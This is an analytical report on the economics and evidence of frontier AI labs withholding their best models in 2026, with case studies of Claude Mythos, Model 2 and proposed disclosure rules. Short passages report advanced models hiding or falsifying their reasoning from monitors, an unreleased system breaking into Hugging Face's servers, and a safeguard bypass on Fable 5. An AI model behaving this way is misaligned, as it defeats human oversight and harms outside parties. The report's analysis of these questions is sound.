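With these assumptions, the lab gains $4.1 billion by withholding the model ($2.7 billion from the longer lead and $1.4 billion from research) and gives up $5.0 billion. Selling is better by $0.9 billion. The lab would break even with 2.7 extra months of lead.

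That is a lot to gain from three months of withholding. Withholding a model for three months can delay rivals by at most three months, because on release they get everything they would have got earlier, plus whatever they worked out in the meantime. The delay comes close to three months only if rivals can make almost no progress without seeing the model. DeepSeek could make progress before o1, since it had already published the algorithm it later used for R1. The limit would matter much less if the lab could do something decisive during those three months, as the strongest arguments for withholding assume.

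### What AI researchers expected

Seventeen of 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a frontier lab.

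The team also asked whether labs would release a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep it internal, four expected a public release, and six gave a mixed answer, for example that it would vary by company. Their arguments mostly correspond to terms in the break-even rule.

| Argument | Interviews | Part of the rule it affects |
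|---|---|---|
| A release would help competitors | 12 | Extra lead |
| Compute is scarce | 10 | Freed compute |
| Others could distil, copy or misuse the model | 6 | Extra lead |
| Labs need revenue and investors | 10 | Lost profit, cost of capital |
| The government would intervene | 7 | None |
| Companies differ in culture and business model | 6 | Lost profit |
| Customers know more valuable uses than the lab does | 4 | Lost profit |
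| Secrets would get out anyway | 3 | Extra lead |

The counts show how often each argument came up, and one person could raise several. Ten people mentioned financial pressure but only four predicted a public release, so at least six mentioned the pressure without predicting a release.

The sample probably leans towards people who take automated research seriously, because the team found some of the 182 researchers it invited through papers on self-improving AI and asked participants to suggest others. One person sorted the arguments into categories, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. The interviews took place before most of the growth in revenue and agent use during 2026.

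### How much research the freed compute buys

The argument from scarce compute has a limit. If a lab spends a share *s* of its compute on serving customers and moves all of it to research, research compute grows by

$$\frac{s}{1-s}$$

When *s* is less than a third, closing to all customers gives researchers less than 50% more compute. Anthropic's *s* was about 27% in the first half of 2026, so its researchers would have gained about 37%. The lab in the example withholds only its newest model, and if it divides its compute the same way as Anthropic, the $1.4 billion of compute it frees would give its researchers about 19% more.

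Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling each year. At that rate, it takes about three and a half months to grow by half and about six weeks to grow by 19%. Moving compute from customers to researchers is therefore like getting a few months' growth early. A lab can do it only once, and the lost revenue makes further growth harder to pay for.

The extra $5.4 billion of sales would use $1.4 billion of compute. A lab that can buy more chips would do better to serve the customers and spend the revenue on almost four times as much compute as those customers used. It has to choose between customers and research only when it can't get more chips. Anthropic could still rent extra chips in the third quarter. The example assumes that they cost twice as much as usual, so a dollar of freed compute is worth $2. A lab that could rent more at that price would have no reason to value its own compute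 any higher.

A former frontier-lab researcher in the interview study thought the value might be much greater, suggesting that $100,000 of compute could do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

OpenAI's figures on its own staff allow a rough check. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median use of agents in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Across the department, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By October, the median was $2,400 a day and agents worked an average of 5.7 days per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that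 take researchers* (2026).

At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use about $600,000 of agent work a year, which would cost about $150,000 to run at the 25 cents per dollar assumed above. OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents do as much work as ten without, so each person gets two-thirds more done. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, that is $667,000 of extra work, or about $4.40 for each dollar of compute.

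That is less than half the former researcher's guess and slightly more than the $3.90 that customers would pay for the same compute. It is also an average, whereas the rule depends on the value of the next dollar. Researchers presumably give agents the most useful work first, so another hour of agent time is probably worth less than the average hour. The best use of freed compute might be experiments rather than more agent time. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit on research as agents remove other bottlenecks.

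A lab that withheld a model would still have other uses for its chips. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the chips it allotted to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% over the next week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed compute to other models, but the figures don't show how useful that work was.

### How many rivals are close

The extra lead ends when the first rival catches up, so each additional rival makes withholding riskier. Suppose that each close rival has a 20% chance of reaching the same capability on its own during the three months, and that the lab gains no extra lead if any of them does. With *n* rivals, the expected extra lead is

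$$L = 3 \times 0.8^n$$

The table shows how much the lab gains or loses by withholding the model instead of selling it, for three possible values of a dollar of freed compute.

| Close rivals | Expected extra lead | Compute worth $1 | Compute worth $2 | Compute worth $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 months | −$1.0 billion | +$0.4 billion | +$3.2 billion |
| 1 | 2.4 months | −$1.8 billion | −$0.4 billion | +$2.4 billion |
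| 3 | 1.5 months | −$3.0 billion | −$1.6 billion | +$1.2 billion |
| 5 | 1.0 month | −$3.7 billion | −$2.3 billion | +$0.5 billion |

If each dollar of compute is worth $2 in research, withholding pays only when no rival is close, and Anthropic has at least two close rivals, OpenAI and Google. If chips are so scarce that each dollar is worth $4, the lab gains by withholding even with five rivals, though about three-quarters of the benefit then comes from the compute that withholding frees. The table also leaves out the cost of losing customers, which a rival can take by putting its own model on sale first.

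The 20% depends on how far ahead the lab already is. A rival that is a year behind is very unlikely to catch up in three months, so the lab's situation is close to the top row. But a lab with such a long lead could also charge high prices for its model, so it would give up more profit by withholding it. If the lead is only a month or two, a rival will probably catch up within the three months whether or not it sees the model.

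### How much the model speeds up research

Agents were clearly getting better at research during 2026. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that take four to eight. Part of that rise may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. Staff complained about the agents' judgement. When asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

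The best outside estimate of the effect on progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI help alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The overall figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and progress on messier work may be slower.

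A lab gets this help whether or not it sells the model. Withholding only keeps the help from rivals, so what matters is how much faster they would work if they could buy it. Suppose a rival works at pace *b* with the new model and at pace *c* with its own models and whatever else is on sale. Withholding the model for *W* months then delays the rival by

$$L = W\left(1 - \frac{c}{b}\right)$$

The next table applies this to a three-month delay and one rival. All the paces except the 1.7 are invented. The assumptions are the same as before, except that the value of a month of lead now rises in proportion to the lab's own research pace, because a faster lab gets further in that month.

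| Lab's pace | Rival's pace with the model | Rival's pace without it | Extra lead | Value of that lead | Gain or loss from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 months | $0.3 billion | −$3.3 billion |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 months | $2.8 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 2.1 months | $16.8 billion | +$13.2 billion |

If research moves at about the pace METR found, the lab loses heavily by withholding the model to slow its rival's research. If research moves at ten times the old pace, the lab gains far more than it loses. Withholding becomes profitable somewhere above three times the old pace, and that threshold would be lower if the rival could also learn a lot by distilling the model. Withholding would be less useful against a rival short of chips, which would gain less from access.

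### The case for withholding

If a lab can win the race during the months it stays ahead, profit from sales matters little. Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that automated research could make this possible, because the leading lab would be best able to extend its lead. It might then have no reason to release a highly capable model until it had one that rivals couldn't match. Hiding its progress could also slow the race, since competitors react to one another's releases.

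They cite the International AI Safety Report for the idea that the winner could take everything, but that report argues this on different grounds: training a model costs a great deal and answering a question costs a few cents, so a leader can capture the market by serving huge numbers of people. That is a reason to sell quickly, and only the argument about automated research favours secrecy.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (December 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls for a rule requiring labs to release models before using them to build successors, because he expects labs to have incentives not to. He argues that as research speeds up, a model released a few months late is further behind the lab's best, so releasing the best one gives more away. Before a release, a lab also has to build safeguards and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners,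 and train the model in skills its researchers don't need, such as slide design. Patel also thinks labs may fear a public or government reaction if each new model threatens more jobs.

But Patel expects the benefits to shrink. A lab would earn much more in the long run by being first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than by selling a little more of today's models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes him describing the labs as "RSI companies that happen to be serving users on the way". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.

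Patel's evidence comes from a leaked letter to investors by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner estimates that Anthropic's own staff account for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. He also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's compute goes to research or its own use of Claude. Citing the same letter, 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, reports that internal use of Claude took about 15% of compute in September. If that 15% is a third of the compute that runs Claude, customers use about 30%, which is consistent with the estimate for research and internal use.

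Anthropic's customers also paid for its research compute, so the share of compute that customers use is a poor guide to how much a lab needs them.

The work of releasing a model also looks cheap. If it took 200 engineers who each cost $1 million a year, three months of their time would come to $50 million, just over 1% of the profit in the example. A release could hurt the lab more if it tied up the engineers best able to speed up research, or if it led to costly new regulation. Staff may also resist a release. Parekh cites an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models can be safely released.

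The prize for being first could still outweigh all of this. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of AI improving AI, produces systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Suppose the winner gains $2 trillion, roughly what Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading. At Erdil's 20%, giving up $5.0 billion to withhold a model would be worthwhile if it raised the lab's chance of winning, should an explosion happen, by at least 1.25 percentage points, and at 50% the threshold would be 0.5 points.

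But withholding might instead lower the lab's chance of winning, which would weaken a case that otherwise seems very strong. The $5.4 billion of lost sales is more than half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. A rival that kept selling could spend that much more on its own research.

### The case for continuing to sell

A start-up founder in the interview study thought people overestimate the chance that labs will keep models secret. The founder said labs need to raise "another $20 billion every year", which depends on "managing investor expectations and showing revenue growth".

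By late 2026 this was less true of Anthropic, which had large reserves and raised $81.3 billion in a single share sale, so it could afford one slow quarter. But if it had withheld a model just before the sale and got 5% less for its shares as a result, it would have lost about $4 billion instead of the $1 billion in the example. A lab that plans to withhold a model should raise money before its growth slows.

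The founder also assumes that investors reward only sales. Some do care about research, but even Aschenbrenner's case for Anthropic depends heavily on customers. Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding, according to 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026). He expects superintelligence in 2028, but he also predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will together reach more than $1 trillion of annualised revenue by the end of 2027. In one of his scenarios for reaching that total, 50,000 companies each spend about $20 million a year on Claude. An investor who bought shares on that forecast would be unhappy if Anthropic stopped selling its best models.

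Even investors who believe in rapid AI progress can run short of money. Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that Aschenbrenner's fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter. A lab that relied on a few such backers could lose its funding if their other investments lost money.

Selling also helps a lab only if it has time to spend the money. New data centres can take years to build, and few chips are available at short notice. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation from METR's results leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In that case, much of the revenue would arrive too late to buy useful compute, and a lab would do better to use the chips it already had. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave plenty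 of time. A lab that doesn't know which timeline is right has a reason to keep selling for now, because it can stop later but can't recover missed sales.

### Whether the lead lasts

Liberty puts the central question as whether a lab's private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". Each unreleased model may help the lab build the next, while rivals catch up through their own research, departing employees and theft. If the lead grows by a fraction *g* each quarter through faster research and shrinks by a fraction *d* through catching up, then

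$$\text{lead after } t \text{ quarters} = \text{lead now} \times (1 + g - d)^t$$

A three-month lead with *g* at 30% and *d* at 20% grows to 4.4 months after a year. If those values are swapped, it shrinks to 2.0 months. Small differences in how fast knowledge spreads can therefore determine whether withholding pays over several years.

There is some evidence for compounding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from speeding up further. But that finding concerns Anthropic's own pace, and a lead grows only if rivals speed up less. The measured gap between the leaders and their followers narrowed during 2026, the same year METR found Anthropic moving about twice as fast as before. That gap was between models on sale, though, and the gap to the labs' internal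 models may have widened.

A lab can also protect its research without withholding its products. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers", but continued to sell Claude to the public.

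Theft is harder to guard against. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that labs should stop improving their algorithms until their weights and research secrets are safe from theft. If they continue, he warns, China could steal a superintelligent model while AI is rapidly improving itself. Such a theft would end a lab's lead whether or not it had been selling the model, but a lab that had been selling it would at least have the revenue.

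## Have labs held back their best models, and why?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. The company said it had spent six months of that time making the model safer. Its technical report left out the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. In 2019, OpenAI had also held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared that people would use it to write convincing fake text.

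Those models could do little AI research, so OpenAI had little to gain from using them in private. By the previous section's estimates, keeping a model private becomes profitable only when it makes research several times faster. Labs that followed their commercial interest in 2026 should therefore have sold their best models fairly soon, but grown more reluctant to sell as their research sped up.

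### Claude Mythos

The public learned about Claude Mythos by accident in late March 2026, when a mistake in Anthropic's publishing software exposed a draft announcement. The draft described a model larger than Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time. Mowshowitz's *AI #162* quotes the draft as calling Mythos "very expensive" to serve. Anthropic was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release".

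On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not sell the model to the public. Instead it set up *Project Glasswing*, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue that month was running at $30 billion a year, so the credits were worth at most a little over a day's revenue.

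Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to everyone.

| 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 approved organisations | $125 |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Anyone | $50 |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | $50 |
| June 12 to July 1 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers, after a government order | – |
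| Late 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | $40 |

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview in April because of the risk of hacking. The model had already found thousands of security flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, and criminals could have used it to do the same. The later releases fit this explanation, because by the end of the year anyone could use most of the model's abilities but still had to apply for the full hacking abilities. A lab that only wanted to save compute would have had no reason to single out hacking. However, LLM Stats, a site that tracks AI models, points out that Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the company's judgement against a published rule.

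Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared the worry about misuse but thought Anthropic probably lacked the chips to serve Mythos widely. The leaked draft supports the idea of a chip shortage, as does the 60% drop in price before the general release. Chips were still scarce in June, when Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge separately until it had more capacity. But a lab that is short of chips can charge more, as Mowshowitz observed about Mythos. Scarce compute may explain why Anthropic was in no hurry, but not why it chose its customers by their role in security.

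The restriction also made distillation harder, because Anthropic could easily watch about 50 known customers. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-weight developers then copy. Yet Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google, one of its closest rivals, and to Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which all develop their own models. So it can't have been trying very hard to hide the model from American competitors, although it may have wanted to keep it from Chinese ones.

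Others saw the programme as good publicity. Paulo Shakarian, a computer scientist at Syracuse University, told Nolan that it would appeal to companies' security chiefs. Sam Altman called it "fear-based marketing", according to Index.vn's *Sam Altman criticizes Anthropic's Claude Mythos marketing as fear-based*. Both explanations could be right even if the danger is real.

Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, said the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its safeguards. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) notes that the release came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO. A strong new product helps a company sell shares, so Anthropic's commercial interests probably favoured release.

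Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters while it withheld Mythos, even though the public could use a model of that class for only about three days of the second quarter. Meanwhile, Anthropic moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. The earlier guess that sales would stay flat without the newest models therefore looks too pessimistic, at least for a lab that keeps improving the models it sells. Sales might have grown faster if Mythos had been on general sale, but Anthropic would have needed the chips to serve it.

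### The government order

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer.

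The order gave no details of the government's concern. In a statement quoted by Stratechery, Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers, had apparently reported the technique. Customers got the models back on July 1.

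The order gave Anthropic a good excuse to keep the models to itself, but it sent senior staff to Washington to argue for the models' return. Stratechery asks why, if Mythos is so dangerous, Anthropic released Fable at all and then fought a government that seemed to agree about the danger. Anthropic said its safeguards were good enough. It also stood to lose sales of its newest product just after filing for an IPO.

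The previous section's break-even rule left out this risk of selling. Once a model is public, anyone can look for a way around its safeguards, and one success may lead the government to take the product off the market. Keeping the model internal would have prevented the public from testing its safeguards, but it might not have protected the company from a government order, since this order also applied to foreign staff.

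### Models that stayed inside

Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal model, Model 2, in a risk report on August 14. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company saw a clear improvement on many internal tasks and had no plans to release the model. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic's staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data.

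Model 2 is the closest known case to a hoarded model, since it was better than anything Anthropic sold and the company used it privately. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. That is believable, because preparing a model for customers takes work, and a lab may prefer to save that work for a bigger improvement. Customers may also have benefited indirectly if Anthropic used Model 2's data to train the models it sells.

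The autumn's mathematical proofs also came from models that nobody could buy. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mowshowitz had remarked in the spring that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was not showing off what its unreleased models could do in mathematics, but by November Anthropic was doing so.

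A lab that wanted the longest possible lead would not have announced these results, because announcing them lets rivals know what can be done. The labs evidently valued the attention more than a longer lead, perhaps partly because proofs impress investors.

### Staff who want to stop releasing

Mills reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were far more powerful than any on sale and that the companies struggled to contain even in tests. Some researchers said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them.

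Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...*, reports that staff were debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training stronger models. In July, Kantrowitz also recommended selling products while keeping the model private, purely as a way to make more money.

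OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." There is good evidence for that last point. In July an OpenAI system that no customer had ever used broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later described the system as an internal research prototype.

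The employees were anonymous, and Mills gives no test results for the models they described. They worried that executives would choose profit over safety by releasing the models, which also conflicts with the theory that profit leads labs to hoard them.

### Telling a safety motive from a commercial one

How a lab uses a model it has withheld is some evidence of why it withheld it. If the lab fears that criminals will misuse the model, it can reasonably let vetted staff use it. If it fears that nobody can control the model, using it to build an even stronger one makes little sense. Patel compares this to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. A lab that called a model uncontrollable and then used it heavily for research would seem to care more about its lead than about the danger. Model 2 isn't such a case, because Anthropic rated the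 risk from its models as low and never gave danger as the reason for keeping Model 2 private.

The timing of a release can also help show why a lab held a model back. A lab protecting its lead would wait until a rival had nearly caught up, while a lab worried about misuse would wait until its safeguards worked. In April, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release similar models in six to 18 months. Anthropic released Fable 5 two months later, so by Graham's estimate it gave up at least four months as the only company with such a model.

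Restrictions aimed at competitors are harder to interpret. Stratechery argues that Fable 5's limits on helping to build frontier AI mean Anthropic doesn't think anyone else should be building it. A company could hold that view out of concern for safety or only for profit, and the restrictions would hurt its competitors just as much either way.

The best evidence would be a choice that costs the lab money and brings it no commercial benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In his newest example, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes him calling the delay "very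 substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Six weeks of delay would cost about $1.8 billion at the previous section's rough value of $1.3 billion for a month of lead. But Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend). Protecting the weights from thieves also protects the company's lead, and the chips could do other work in the meantime, so the true cost may be much lower. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the essay came out, which suggests that investors did not mind the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

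Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. Stratechery doubts that the company's safety and profit motives can be separated. It argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their safety arguments, and that those arguments keep leading to policies that suit the business. If so, even an honest account from the company wouldn't show how it would act if safety and profit conflicted.

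### Pressure to release

Altman has been the most prominent critic of restricted access. He said in April that OpenAI would "err on the side of larger releases", although it would release very dangerous models "in different ways". In July, when Big Technology was making the case for hoarding, he said he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands" and called concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". By October he was arguing that AI's benefits justified accepting some misuse, scams and hacks (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*).

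OpenAI has acted more cautiously than those statements suggest. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 but, much like Anthropic, at first let only trusted testers use the strongest hacking abilities. Altman also has a business reason to criticise restrictions, since OpenAI competes with Anthropic for the same customers.

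Astra came out less than five months after Mythos Preview, slightly sooner than the early end of Graham's forecast. If Anthropic had still been withholding its Mythos-class models, it would have lost much of the advantage of having them first. Customers had also complained about Fable 5's cost, data rules and refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that, in the same week Astra came out, Anthropic released updated versions to address these complaints. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to show investors fast growth while persuading governments that their models were safe.

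### Proposed limits on private use

Amodei also promises in his essay that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He proposes a law requiring a longer wait, which Parekh gives as 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary 14-day wait absurdly short. He imagines Claude might need six more generations to reach a critical level of ability, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

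A 90-day waiting period would reduce what a lab gains by keeping a new model private, because the lab couldn't immediately use it to speed up research. But the lab could wait 90 days without selling the model and then use it in secret. Patel wants to prevent this with an amendment that would bar labs from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Labs could still take time to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research as long as Fable was on sale.

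This rule would have changed what Anthropic did in 2026. Anthropic has said that its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development. Under the amendment, it could not have used a Mythos-class model to build a successor before September 7, 90 days after Fable 5's release. It could not have used Model 2 for this at all without releasing some version of it.

Patel argues that a lab has to solve the problems of public release anyway before it can trust a model to build its successor. This argument is more convincing for loss of control than for misuse. Millions of strangers can use a public model, and some will try to break its safeguards, but a lab can choose which employees use an internal one. A model could therefore be too risky to release and still be fairly safe when used by a small, closely watched team.

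The amendment would also help rivals. They could study the new model, collect its answers and use it for ordinary programming for 90 days before its developer could use it to develop a successor. That is a long time when followers are only three to eight months behind. Patel wants the rule to cover the whole industry, so American labs would all give up the same advantage, but an American law would not bind labs in China. A lab might also obey in name only by releasing a version so restricted that few people wanted it.

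### How far ahead are the internal models?

Outsiders can date a few of the gaps between internal and public models. In the table, GPT-4's gap starts at the end of training. The other gaps start at the first public evidence of each model, so those gaps were actually longer.

| Model | Already existed by | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | November 2019 | At least 9 months |
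| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Mythos class | Late March 2026 | June 9, 2026 (as Fable 5) | At least 10 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 7, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | At least 4 weeks |
| Model 2 | August 14, 2026 | None planned | – |

The gaps seem to shrink, but that may only reflect how late the public heard about the newer models. A shorter gap can also mean a larger difference in ability if progress is faster. METR measured progress at Anthropic at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and at that pace two months of work brings almost as much progress as four months did before.

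The size of the gap also depends on which models are compared. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%, according to LLM Stats. That was a large gap for Anthropic's customers, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, only 2.4 points below Anthropic's restricted model.

Even the labs are finding it harder to measure the gap between their released and unreleased models. Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The published proofs show that the unreleased models can do at least that much mathematics, but outsiders can infer little from them about how well the same models would run a business or design a chip.

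*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines SB 53, the California law behind the quarterly risk summaries, and the European Union's code of practice, which asks for a description of how a lab uses its models. Neither specifies what labs must make public about their internal models. The paper proposes that labs publish a few test scores for these models, explain how the models relate to the ones on sale, and state what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to them. Labs would update the scores after each major internal upgrade or every 90 days, whichever came first.

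That share would be especially useful for spotting a lab that had begun to hold back its best models, because it should rise when staff move to a much better private model. Competitors could also notice the rise and speed up their own research in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only rounded or summarised figures and giving the details to regulators or auditors in confidence.

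For now, the public mostly depends on what the labs volunteer. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission, in a September essay, that however long Anthropic's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the labs with the same access as employees. They could see how much better the internal models are and what staff use them for, but what they could tell the public would still depend on how much the lab was allowed to remove from their reports.
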